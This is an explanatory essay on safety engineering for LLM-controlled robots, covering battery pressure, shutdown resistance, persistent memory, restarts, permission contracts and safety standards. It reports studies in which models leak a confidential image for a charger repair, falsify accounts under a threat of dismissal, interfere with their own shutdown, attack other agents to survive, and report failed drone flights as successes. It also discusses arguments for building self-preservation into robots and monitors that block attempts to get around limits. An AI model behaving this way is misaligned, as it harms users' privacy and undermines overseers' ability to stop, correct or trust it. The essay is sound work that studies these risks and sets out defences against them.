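A conventional charging controller can respond to a low battery only by sending the robot to the dock when the charge falls below a threshold. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) describes a more careful version, which accepts a new route only if each robot can follow it and still reach the charger with its reserve intact. Neither version could respond to a low battery by revealing a secret, because neither can take any other action.

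A language model receives the battery reading as text, alongside its instructions, user messages and tool results. The reading can influence anything the model writes next, including decisions unrelated to charging. Several experiments suggest that a low battery or a threatened shutdown changes how some models behave, but most of these experiments used simulations and models that are now old.

### A confidential image in exchange for a repair

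In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues reported a test of whether pressure would make the language model on Butter-Bench's wheeled office robot do something it shouldn't. They let the battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of an open laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked as confidential, about staff who were losing their jobs.

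Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. It said the screen showed what looked like an email inbox, and Sharrock and colleagues caution that it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 declined to read out or share the text on the screen, but when the user offered to come and close the laptop, it described exactly where the laptop was. The paper gives one exchange for each of these two models and none for any others.

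The test also had no control condition in which the same models got the same request with a full battery and a working charger. Opus 4.1 might have sent the picture anyway if it took the document for an ordinary inbox. GPT-5's directions were a natural reply to someone who offered to fix a security problem. GPT-5 also said it would go back to the dock to recharge, which suggests it may not have believed the charger was broken.

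So the test shows that both models could leak information from a robot's camera, but not that the low battery made them do it. Researchers would need about 80 runs with a low battery and 80 with a full one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the leak rate from 20% to 40%.

### Twenty-five failed attempts to dock

The idea for the test came from a fault during the early development of Butter-Bench. The battery was running down, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first it replied sensibly, suggesting after two failed attempts that someone check the dock's power and look for obstacles in front of it. By about the twentieth attempt, it was writing pages of alarmed text, with mock error messages, an "existential crisis", notes from a robot's therapy session and lyrics for a musical about docking.

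A falling battery may not have caused this. In the published excerpts, the charge reads 19% both after the first failures and in the song about the 25th failure. Meanwhile, the model's context filled up with failures and its own increasingly strange replies. Language models tend to continue the style of the text in their context, so one joke makes the next more likely. The replies also borrow from fiction, including a famous line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they are not good evidence that the model felt anything.

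Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing close to Sonnet 3.5's monologue. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither result is strong evidence about current ones. In any case, a harness that stopped after three failed attempts and alerted a person would have ended the episode while the model's advice was still useful.

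### Experiments that varied the threat

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) included a comparison. Its agents lived on a simulated grid, lost energy with every step and died when their energy reached zero. The prompt never told them to survive. In one experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure, either by a safe path or through deadly poison.

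When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it crossed poison, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six runs per condition. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, presumably because it killed them. An agent that refused may simply have worked out that it would die before reaching the treasure.

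The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4o. When two agents were about to run out of energy with no source nearby, it attacked the other agent in 83% of runs, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the runs with either wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

Threats of dismissal have produced similar differences between models. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's annual accounts. In the prompt, they warned each model that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal and said that its work might not be fully monitored. All four reported the profitable years correctly. In the third loss-making year, three reported a false profit in 80% of runs, and the fourth did so in 40%. This comparison of profitable and loss-making years can't separate the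 effect of the threat from the effect of pressure to report good news.

Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 invented scenarios and asked for both public and private reasoning. In its private reasoning, GPT-5-Chat chose a harmful way to keep itself running in 92.7% of cases, compared with 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, which refused to answer about a third of the time. Asking a model to make up private thoughts encourages role play, so the highest figures may overstate how often models would act this way with real tools. But the models differed enough that engineers should test the one they plan to use.

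### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a sufficiently advanced AI system will tend to protect itself whatever its goal, unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores badly against its goal. This gives the robot a reason to avoid being turned off even without a fear of death or a separate wish to survive.

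Suppose a robot values only completed deliveries. It has ten left, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, so it loses an average of half a delivery to the switch. If disabling the switch takes only a tenth of the time a delivery takes, the robot does better by disabling it. Recharging helps for the same reason, because a flat battery also ends the deliveries. Engineers want the robot to recharge but not to disable the switch, and a goal that counts only deliveries favours both.

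With one delivery left, the expected loss is 0.05 of a delivery, so disabling the switch is no longer worth the time. This supports Pihlakas's case for bounded goals, although a robot that could disable the switch with almost no effort would still gain by doing so.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, some of which may favour obedience. If the delivery robot also treated defying a stop request as a loss of five deliveries, it would leave the switch alone. People also usually ask an agent to stop when they have noticed a problem, so an agent that takes this into account should expect worse results from carrying on.

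Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. He does not expect critics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and a robot that resisted could injure someone in a far more ordinary situation. His objections show that resistance isn't inevitable, but an engineer still has to make sure that the robot's other goals outweigh its incentive to resist.

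According to Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model driving a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Critics of related tests on computers blame ambiguous instructions for such behavior. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs when its instructions told it to allow shutdown. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in every run, even when told that a newer model would replace it.

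Google DeepMind concludes that the original behaviour came from a misguided attempt to finish the task. A reader replied in a comment on the post that Omohundro's argument predicts exactly this, since the model resisted because shutdown would stop it from finishing. The two explanations are compatible. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the post warns that they may not work in other settings, and people will often give household robots vague orders.

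### Robots with something to lose

Omohundro treats self-preservation as a danger to guard against, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building it into robots in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as an overall goal, as living things do. Their robots would have soft bodies full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would register as a threat. The robots would learn to connect such internal signals with events around them.

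Concern for its own survival is expected to make a robot more flexible. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot might invent solutions its engineers had not programmed. Man and Damasio also suggest that internal signals of this kind could become an equivalent of feelings. To keep people safe, they would give the robot empathy by linking its feelings to those of others. Science News calls this safeguard perhaps "a bit optimistic".

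Building robots to value their own survival makes the shutdown problem harder. A delivery robot has a reason to protect itself only while it has deliveries to make, but a robot that values its own survival always has a reason. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a newer version of the argument for such robots, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues including Damasio (2025) concede that these agents might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities.

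One experiment they cite weakens that reply. Simulated agents that could observe a partner's needs helped the partner only when the experimenters made those needs part of the agents' own drive. Vulnerability alone did not produce care, so engineers would have to build care in separately and check that it worked.

Others doubt that such a robot could have anything at stake. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that living things have real needs because they continually produce and maintain themselves, whereas a robot that engineers assembled from parts only behaves as though it cares. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises an ethical objection to building robots that do have feelings, arguing that artificial consciousness is likely to involve artificial suffering. A robot that only behaves as though it cares could still block its stop button, so the safety problem exists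 whether or not it has feelings.

For battery management, the proposal offers little that a good charging controller doesn't. It might help the robot handle damage that nobody anticipated, but that benefit would have to be large to justify giving the robot a reason to resist its operator.

### Keeping the charger and the stop button outside the model

The simplest protection is a stop circuit that the model's choices can't affect. A physical button should connect to a separate safety controller that the model can't change with any tool or file available to it. On a drone or a humanoid, the button should start a landing or a controlled sit instead of cutting the power. A button that only sends the model a request to stop is useful for ordinary pauses, but not in an emergency.

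Software outside the model should control charging too, because a drone with a falling battery has a deadline for turning back. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) found that a model has no clock and cannot meet deadlines. In the same tests, the model reported 23 failed flights as successes after the server sent a true message that sounded like completion. Usually the message was "success", which meant only that the server had accepted a command. A harness should therefore report that a robot is charging only after it measures current flowing into the battery.

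Another option is to train the model to have no preference between short and long runs, as researchers did with simulated agents in experiments that Thorstad discusses. He argues that such agents give up useful work, because they are just as likely to choose a short run even when a longer one would achieve far more. A robot trained this way would also have no incentive to recharge, so it would still need a separate charging controller.

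The model still needs some energy figures to plan well. Suppose a robot can use 30 Wh before it has to recharge, and its three deliveries would take 20, 14 and 14 Wh. Given these figures, the model can choose the two 14 Wh deliveries and complete both before recharging. Without them, it might start with the 20 Wh delivery, and the harness would then have to block the other two.

A harness can provide those figures without any alarming text about the battery.

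| Fact | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy available above the reserve | Model | It has to choose jobs that fit |
| Estimated energy cost of each job | Model | It has to compare jobs |
| Time until the robot is available again | Model | It may need to reschedule or tell a user |
| Voltage, current and raw charge | Charging controller | The controller acts on them directly |
| Repeated docking errors | Harness and a person | Someone may have to repair the dock |

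Leaving out details of the battery's condition may do little harm. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) compared two conventional drone planners. Both accounted for energy use, but only one also used the battery's state. They chose the same route when starting from 92% charge but different routes from 55%, where the extra information brought modest improvements. A harness could therefore give the model more detail as the charge falls, although that is also when the information is most likely to affect the model's other decisions.

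Performance drops much more when the model isn't given facts the task depends on. *AeroGen* (2026) varied what a language model received when it wrote drone missions. Without information about the surroundings, the model's delivery programs could not reliably avoid obstacles. An energy budget is also a fact the task depends on when a robot has more work than it can finish on one charge.

A model may not correctly use the facts it is given. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 plans how a simulated robot should build a wall. A second language model checks the plan against a list of rules, including that the battery charge must never fall below zero, and repairs any step that breaks a rule. Ordinary code could do the battery check by subtracting the energy each step uses from the charge.

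Conventional software can also handle the detailed assignment of drones. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) paired a language model with an optimiser that matched drones to search areas. The combination was more reliable and used fewer resources than having the model assign drones directly.

A model can't suggest repairing a broken dock, as Sonnet 3.5 did at first, if the fault is hidden from it. The harness could instead send the error log to a separate model that can advise a person but can't control the robot.

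A harness can't hide every sign of a low battery from the model. The robot's camera may show a dark charging light, or a user may tell the model that its battery is dying and offer to help. So the rule against sharing confidential images has to hold at any charge level, whatever the model is promised in return. A harness can enforce this by blocking images from restricted areas or requiring a person's approval before the robot sends them.

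## Does persistent memory make a robot safer, and what must survive a restart or a new body?

A robot that has left the kitchen can't see the stove, but if it has a record of turning it on an hour ago, it can go back and check. Persistent memory makes the robot safer in this case. But if the same robot relies on an old record that the hallway is clear, it may head towards a door that someone has since closed. Whether memory helps depends on how the robot uses its records when the home, or the robot itself, may have changed.

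### What a robot needs to remember

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* divides an agent's memory into short-term memory for the current task, long-term memory kept across tasks, and logs of what the agent did and what happened. A household robot needs short-term memory to track which cups it has carried. It also needs to remember, over weeks and months, where things are, how each of its tools tends to fail, what people prefer, and how worn its parts are.

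Thea, the harness built by Wang and colleagues, keeps most of this in four places.

| Store | Contents | When Thea updates it | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Notes | Goal, current phase, list of events | After each tool result | Until the task ends |
| Scene graph | Objects, positions, time last seen | After new images and confirmed actions | Until newer evidence replaces them |
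| General memory file | Preferences, conventions, lessons | At the end of a task | Across sessions |
| Tool experience files | How each tool succeeds and fails | At the end of a task | Across sessions |

Coding agents have little use for the last store, because a tool such as text search works as described every time. A robot tool that runs a trained policy works only some of the time, and the robot has to learn when. Thea's file for opening drawers includes a note that if no gap appears after a pull, the robot should move forward before trying again. The harness adds a summary of each file to the tool's description, so the model reads it when deciding whether to call the tool.

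When a task ends, one model call sorts the Task Notes into general knowledge and lessons about particular tools, and gives each item a confidence score. The harness saves only the items that score above a threshold. An evaluator's verdict alone never becomes a lesson, because it may be wrong and only the full list of events shows whether the robot recovered.

The harness records an action's result in the scene graph only after the evaluator confirms the action. This keeps out most failed actions, but camera sightings don't need confirmation, and the rule can't help when a person moves something while the robot is in another room.

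### How a true record becomes dangerous

Suppose a robot records at 6 pm that a hot pan is on the stove and the counter beside it is empty. At 6:05, while the robot is in the hall, someone moves the pan to the counter. A user then asks the robot to put the shopping down in the kitchen. The robot relies on its two records, which were accurate when it made them, and plans to set a plastic bag where the pan now stands.

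Stale records do the most harm when nothing else checks the same fact before the robot acts. A newly closed door is usually less dangerous than a hot pan, because Thea takes a fresh distance reading before its base moves. That reading would stop the robot at the door, but it can't detect that the pan is hot.

The simplest protection is a timestamp. Thea gives the model the time each object was last seen, and *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) lists remembered objects separately from visible ones, with the time since each was last seen. The harness can then set an expiry time after which the robot must look again. If people move an object λ times a day on average, at random times, the chance that it has not been moved for *t* days is *e*^(−λ*t*). The last column shows when that chance falls to 95%.

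| Object | Average moves | Still there after an hour | Still there after a day | Look again after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 a day | 85% | 2% | 18 minutes |
| Pan | 1 a day | 96% | 37% | 74 minutes |
| Armchair | 1 a month | 99.9% | 97% | 37 hours |

These rates are illustrative, and real moves cluster around meals and bedtimes. The threshold should also depend on the possible harm. A robot can accept a 5% chance of a wasted trip but not a 5% chance of putting a plastic bag on a hot pan, so it should look at the counter just before it lets go of the bag. PHILIA, the system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), also checks before acting. It uses retrieved memories as background for a plan, then queries the robot for the current scene.

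The location in an expired record is still a good place to start looking. In an example from *CarryOn* (2026), the robot has a record of a Rubik's cube on a garage bench, but the cube is on the dining table. The robot checks the bench, corrects that entry, finds the cube and records its new location. The harness rejects any further plan that doesn't include this update, so the robot can go straight to the table next time.

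A robot with many records can't keep checking all of them. *Memory for Attention* (2026) estimates from past sightings how often each object moves, and schedules checks in proportion to the square root of that rate multiplied by the object's relevance. An object that moves four times as often gets twice as many checks. The benefit depended on good views. From random viewpoints, checks succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the schedule then did worse than the alternative.

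### When looking again doesn't settle the question

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against discarding a record just because the robot can't see the object, which may be hidden behind something. A robot can also miss an object in plain view. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, measured this with Spot, a four-legged robot with four cameras, and a vision-language model that checked for four targets. The model missed the target in 21 of the 63 images where a person could see it. It missed a blue office chair in 10 of 15 images but always detected an orange traffic cone.

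They then sent the robot back to eight viewpoints, six times each. When the model missed the target on one visit, it missed it again on the next 87% of the time. They then took the objects away and repeated the visits. From three viewpoints, the robot recorded six misses in a row both when the chair was in plain view and when it was gone. No formula can distinguish the two situations from these results alone.

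A robot that treats each visit as independent evidence will become confident anyway that the chair is gone. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that the chair is there and misses visible objects a third of the time. If the chair were there, six independent misses would have a probability of (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729, so the robot's confidence that it is there would drop to about 2.5%. In one published method, which Shrote and colleagues adapted for comparison, that confidence dropped to 2.9% whether or not the chair was present.

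In their own method, the robot responds to a failed check by no longer using the remembered place as a destination and exploring elsewhere, without deciding whether the object still exists. Another failed check adds to the evidence only if the robot has moved at least 0.5 m or turned at least 20°. The record and its image stay in memory, and a new sighting makes the place a valid destination again.

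In three trials after a stool was removed, a version that forgot its earlier failed visit chose the old location every time, while the new method never did. The trials shared one history and ended once the robot chose a destination, so they show better choices but not shorter searches. The method can also steer the robot away from an object that is still there. This only wastes time when the object is a stool, but with a hazard the robot should lean toward assuming the object is still there. If it fails to see a hot pan where it last saw one, it should keep treating that part of the counter as dangerous until it finds the pan somewhere else.

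### Does a longer history help?

Berman and colleagues tested how much language models use their history while working on a simulated robot arm. During each run, the team deleted all but the first ten turns of the transcript and the last 12 or six. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some weaker models improved, perhaps because old material had been interfering with their work. The team had to keep the first turns because, without the opening turn, the models stopped following basic conventions and repeated themselves.

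This is weaker evidence against long memory than it may seem. The camera images showed most of what the arm needed, so information from much earlier was of little use. Success rates were also very low when models controlled the arm directly, which could make a drop in performance hard to detect.

By contrast, models reliably failed at tasks that required them to keep track of earlier places. In one, a simulated robot dog followed coloured markers along a winding path, then the markers vanished and the model had to guide the dog back to the start. In another, the model explored a walled area and answered questions about its layout. On the real robot dog in the office corridors, some models acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't, then turned again and walked the wrong way.

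The transcript contained every image and command, but the models could not work out the robot's position from it. Since a plain compass heading helped every model, a harness should get the position from conventional localisation software and give it to the model as text.

Longer tasks benefit more from memory. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports that a system with both short-term and long-term memory succeeded 59.5% of the time on the hardest level of RoboSPA-Long, a benchmark of long tasks. The success rate was 48.5% without long-term memory and 32.1% without short-term memory, so short-term memory again mattered more.

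More history can also make a robot perform worse. *RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) gave robot policies a relevant demonstration followed by a growing number of unrelated sessions. Policies that remembered images did steadily worse as the sessions accumulated. The strongest policy regained its original success rate when it was given only the part of its history that looked most like the current view. A robot can therefore store a lot of history as long as it retrieves selectively.

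### Tests that count hazards as well as successes

Most tests of robot memory measure only task completion. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), for example, measures final success and the completion of each stage on nine household tasks. Neither measure would show that the robot had left a stove on.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated household benchmark that counts safe success, meaning the robot finishes the job and deals with hazards that come up along the way. Some hazards depend on the robot's next action, such as a dusty plate, which is harmless until the robot is about to put an apple on it. Others persist, such as a running tap, and the robot must resolve them before the task ends.

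The system keeps a graph of such conditions, including those now out of view. Before each action, fixed rules compare the graph with the step the robot plans to take next, and a match adds advice to the model's prompt, such as "wipe the plate first". This raised the safe-success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by 30.3 percentage points. The system also learns from each run by checking it against the rules, but this check relies on the same graph. If the graph never included the running tap, the robot could save an unsafe run as a good example.

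A robot with a better memory can still bump into things, so memory doesn't replace the obstacle check beneath the planner. In *MemVLN* (2026), a real humanoid robot followed navigation instructions in a single room. It succeeded in 9 of 30 runs with a memory module and in 12 of 30 with the full system, but with the full system it also made contact with something in 14 of the 30 runs.

Memory of the robot's own condition is a separate problem. When a robot is asked to lift a box, a search for similar records may miss a warning about its motor, because the warning looks nothing like the request. *Persistent Influence Management for Long-Horizon Autonomous Robot Reasoning and Behavior* (Su, 2026) simulated a robot that received an early warning about its right arm and then did 80 tasks. The warning stayed in memory, and the harness added it to the prompt for related tasks.

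| How the robot handled the warning | Severe failures per 80 tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory of it | 2.00 |
| Retrieved when similar to the task | 1.73 |
| Reviewed at intervals, but never shown during a task | 1.90 |
| Shown during related tasks, but the model could retire it | 2.00 |
| Shown during related tasks, with a separate module controlling retirement | 1.53 |

When no separate module controlled when the warning was retired, it disappeared too early in all 30 simulated rounds. The module lets a serious warning fade only after a repair, a replacement or good evidence that the cause has gone, and a run of normal readings isn't enough. Even with the best method, 77% of rounds had at least one severe failure, so the arm still needs a load limit and a temperature cutoff that the model can't override.

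Long-term memory can also make an agent less safe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested software agents on the same ordinary emails in the same order, and agents with memory produced more unsafe responses than one without. Robot tests rarely make this comparison over months of use, so most evidence that memory improves physical safety comes from short simulated tasks.

### False lessons

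Some of that harm occurs when an agent applies a lesson too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks a software agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up. The agent remembers this as a general preference and later acts on high-stakes tasks without checking. Similarly, a robot told not to ask before clearing away empty cups could later throw out a glass of medicine. The lesson should include its scope, in this case empty cups.

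Other lessons are wrong. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learned by writing notes in text files. One had noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders in its group, and its towers became significantly taller after the researchers erased this belief from its notes. The note had made the agent less likely to try placing blocks, which would have shown that the note was wrong.

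A lesson that is correct in one situation can also do harm in another. In Su's simulations, a newly learned grasp raised the chance of success from 54% to 88% on suitable objects but lowered it from 85% to 57% on unsuitable ones. A robot that used the grasp on everything would succeed more often overall only if more than about 45% of the objects were suitable. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most systems pass on past experience without testing whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

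Attackers can exploit the same weakness, because an injected record may look like trusted history, as *SafeCommit* (2026) points out.

Deleting a bad memory entry may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have used it in a plan or another lesson. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found no robot benchmark that tests whether deleting a falsely remembered object from memory also removes it from later plans. Each lesson needs a link to the events behind it so that the harness can find everything that depended on a withdrawn record.

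### Records of private homes

Privacy also matters in deciding how much a robot should keep. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, objects move to new places. A glass, for example, is now usually by the bed. The robot had to find objects by searching up to three rooms, without being told that anyone was ill.

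A language model with the full history of timestamped sightings searched the right room first 85.2% of the time. Adding written summaries made no measurable difference. With summaries alone, the two designs tested scored 76% to 77%. A list of every room where the robot had seen each object, most recent first, scored 82.1% without any language model. Part of the list's lead over the summaries came from updating it after every room instead of every night.

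The summaries had lost the reason for the changes. After the first illness, the three systems that wrote summaries held 426 notes that placed objects where they had been during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone was ill. When Wang and Srivastava told one system the cause, a later update removed that information in seven of eight runs. On the first day of the second illness, the accuracy of the simple list dropped by 31 points, compared with 59 the first time. The accuracy of one summary system dropped by 48 points, almost as much as the first time (51). Only three homes went through both illnesses, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

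The sighting history takes up less than 75 KB a day, or about 27 MB a year, so there is no need to delete it to save space. But in this experiment it also named the residents in each room. Anyone who read it could tell that one person had stayed home for ten days with a glass by the bed. Deleting the records from those ten days would protect that person, but when Wang and Srivastava tried it, the simple list lost all its advantage in the second illness.

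The simple list did not need residents' names, and it was not reliably more or less accurate than the full history. A robot could therefore keep most of the benefit by recording only objects, rooms and times, although even a record of a glass by the bed may reveal something about a resident. *BetaMem* (2026) recommends testing memory accuracy, deletion and access control before deployment.

### Restarting with a hot pan in the gripper

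After a power cut, a robot's software starts again from its files, but the robot's surroundings don't return to an earlier state. If a kitchen robot loses power while lifting a hot pan off the stove, its brakes lock the arm's joints, and the pan may be in the gripper, on the stove or on the floor when the software restarts.

The files can at least narrow the possibilities. Databases write each intended change to disk before they make it, and a harness can do the same. The harness would save "about to lift the pan" before the arm moves and "pan lifted" only after the evaluator confirms it. If the robot restarts and finds the first entry without the second, it should treat the pan's location as unknown. It should also discard any unfinished movement command, as it should after a lost connection.

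Before the arm moves again, the robot has to measure several things afresh.

| What to check | Why the stored value isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Length of the outage | It determines how much else may have changed |
| Joint positions and brakes | The arm may have sagged, or someone may have pushed it |
| Contents and weight of the gripper | Some grippers drop their load without power |
| Temperature of the pan and motors | Both cool over time, and a software estimate may restart at room temperature |
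| People and objects near the arm | Someone may have come to see what went wrong |
| Position of the base | Someone may have rolled the robot aside |
| Battery and sensors | A sensor may have failed to restart |

The weight matters as soon as the brakes release. A 2 kg pan held 0.6 m from the shoulder joint exerts a turning force of about 12 newton-metres. If the controller is set for an empty gripper, the motors will fall short by that amount, and the arm will drop until the controller corrects it.

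The robot needs to know how long an outage lasted to estimate how hot a pan still is. For example, if a pan starts at 180°C in a 22°C room and loses about 63% of its excess heat every 15 minutes, it is still at 103°C after a ten-minute outage but has cooled to 25°C after an hour. If the robot's clock reset during the outage, the robot could mistake one case for the other. It needs a clock with its own battery or, better, a sensor that measures the pan's temperature. If it has neither, it should assume the pan is hot.

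*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends returning the robot and the scene to a safe state before retrying a task. Here that could mean lowering the pan onto a burner that is off. The robot should then ask whether to continue, since the person who wanted dinner may have finished cooking it. If the robot can't tell what it is holding, it should keep its brakes locked and call someone.

Brakes can't hold a drone in the air, so a drone that loses all power in flight falls. It should then stay on the ground until someone inspects it. If only the planner's computer restarts, the autopilot keeps flying the drone, and the planner must get the current position and battery charge from the autopilot before it sends any command.

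### Which memories survive a repair, a new model or a new body?

A restart doesn't change what the robot can do, but a repair or an upgrade may. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that changes in sensors, policies or operating conditions can invalidate earlier memories, and that the system should then retest them, give them less weight or forget them.

Grip force is a good example. A gripper with two fingers holds an object by friction, so each finger must press with a force of at least:

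*F* = *m* × *g* / (2μ)

Here *m* is the object's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), and μ measures how well the finger pads grip. A 0.5 kg glass needs 3.1 newtons (N) per finger with new rubber pads (μ = 0.8) but 8.2 N with smooth, worn ones (μ = 0.3). If the robot remembers that 4 N is enough for this glass, it will drop the glass once the pads wear down.

A remembered command transfers even less well. "Close at 40% strength" means 8 N on a gripper that can exert at most 20 N, but 56 N on one that can exert 140 N, which could shatter the glass. The robot should instead remember facts about the object, such as its weight and how much pressure it can take, and calculate the force for whichever gripper it has.

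Likewise, "the top shelf is within reach" can become false when the memory moves to a shorter robot, but "the top shelf is 1.6 m high" stays true. The harness can compare that height with the new body's embodiment profile, the description of the body that Thea keeps in the model's context.

| Memory | After a model update | After a repair | On a new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things are | Keep | Keep, but check the camera's alignment | Keep if both robots use the same map |
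| People's preferences | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| How a tool fails | Retest if its policy changed | Retest if it uses the repaired part | Treat as a hint only |
| Grip force | Keep if the controller is unchanged | Measure again after work on the gripper | Recalculate |
| Reach | Keep | Check again after work on the arm | Use the new profile |
| Wear | Keep | Reset only for the replaced part | Leave with the old body |

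Even a small repair can throw off a robot's aim. If someone remounts a camera one degree off, the robot will misjudge the position of an object 3 m away by about 5 cm, enough to miss a cup handle. Wear records should stay with the hardware they describe. If a warning about an overheating right arm moves with the agent to a new body, the new robot will protect a healthy arm, and the next user of the old robot will get no warning.

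Some lessons only partly carry over to a new body. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that swung the back of a two-armed robot into a cabinet while turning on the spot. The agent then began checking every movement against the area the base would sweep. Any robot can use that rule, but the shape of the area differs for each body. The same robot overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting. An operator told it to stand up first, and the agent kept this as a rule. A robot with stronger wrists may not need that rule, and one that can't squat has no use for it.

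Some notes compensate for the old model's weaknesses and could hold back a new model, just as ready-made skills that helped an older model held back GPT-6 Astra. Engineers can test for this by running the new model on the same tasks with and without the old notes, preferably in a simulator.

### Separating what a robot learns from what it may do

Memory can also change a robot's limits without anyone deciding to change them. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes. That correction is harmless, but if the robot generalises it to "override grip limits when uncertain", its memory now contains a permission that nobody approved.

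One proposal separates a robot's learning from its permissions. Before deployment, the operator approves a contract that covers the robot's purpose, the things it must never do, the abilities and kinds of memory it may have, the bodies it may use and who may update it. A cryptographic hash of the contract, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, serves as the robot's identity. The hash doesn't cover the robot's skills, memories or model weights, so the robot can keep learning without changing its identity.

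A monitor outside the model checks every proposed action against the contract. It classifies each action by its effects, such as what it changes or uses up, rather than by its name. The robot may learn anything that stays within the contract, and the system logs what it learns. The operator must sign any change that would widen the contract, including a new body or a different supplier's model. The robot could therefore save the tip about the glass shelf by itself, but the monitor would block any grip above the limit, whatever the robot's memory contained.

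Qin and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives. The first was to teach the model the operator's rule and rely on it to generalise. Small open models became more cautious overall instead of learning the specific rule. Two frontier models already made reasonable choices, and the rule didn't change them. The second was to detect a swapped model by its behaviour, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 test questions. A harder test might distinguish them, but a new model could still differ in ways the questions don't cover.

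In a software test, a monitor that tracked the real effects of actions blocked every attempt to get around the limits, while one that checked only the names of actions let most attempts through.

There is much less evidence for robots. The monitor ran only in software, where a program can record exactly which file an action changed. A monitor on a robot would have to predict whether closing the gripper will hold a glass or break it, using the same imperfect sensors as the rest of the robot. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a reliable way to determine an action's effects, which exists only for restricted sets of actions. They also built the system they use as their main example. They know of no test that has followed a single robot through learning, repair and a change of body.

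The operator is another weak point. Someone with 100 robots that each request one new permission a day would probably soon approve the requests without reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance. The original contract can also be too strict for the robot to be of much use, or so loose that the robot can do harm without ever needing a signature.

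The proposal still gives a simple, useful rule for memory. The robot needs approval to save a lesson that would raise a limit on force, speed or access, but not one that makes it more careful or more skilful within its existing limits. But an unchanged hash proves only that nobody has widened the robot's permissions. If worn tyres double the robot's braking distance, the speed limit in the contract may no longer be safe, even though the hash is the same.

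## What evidence do safety standards and law require?

A limit on a robot's speed protects people only if the part that enforces it works when needed. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with the reliability of such parts. Engineers start from a list of hazards. For each hazard, they choose a protective function, decide how reliable it must be, and produce evidence that it meets that requirement. Chatbot developers, by contrast, usually test a system on many questions and report an average score.

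Suppose a robot arm could strike a worker who reaches into its workspace, so a protective function stops the arm whenever someone comes within a metre. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine control systems, bases the function's required reliability on how badly the arm could hurt someone, how often people are near it, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be serious, people are often nearby, and they have a fair chance of escape, the function needs performance level d. If escape is instead nearly impossible, it needs level e.

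| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
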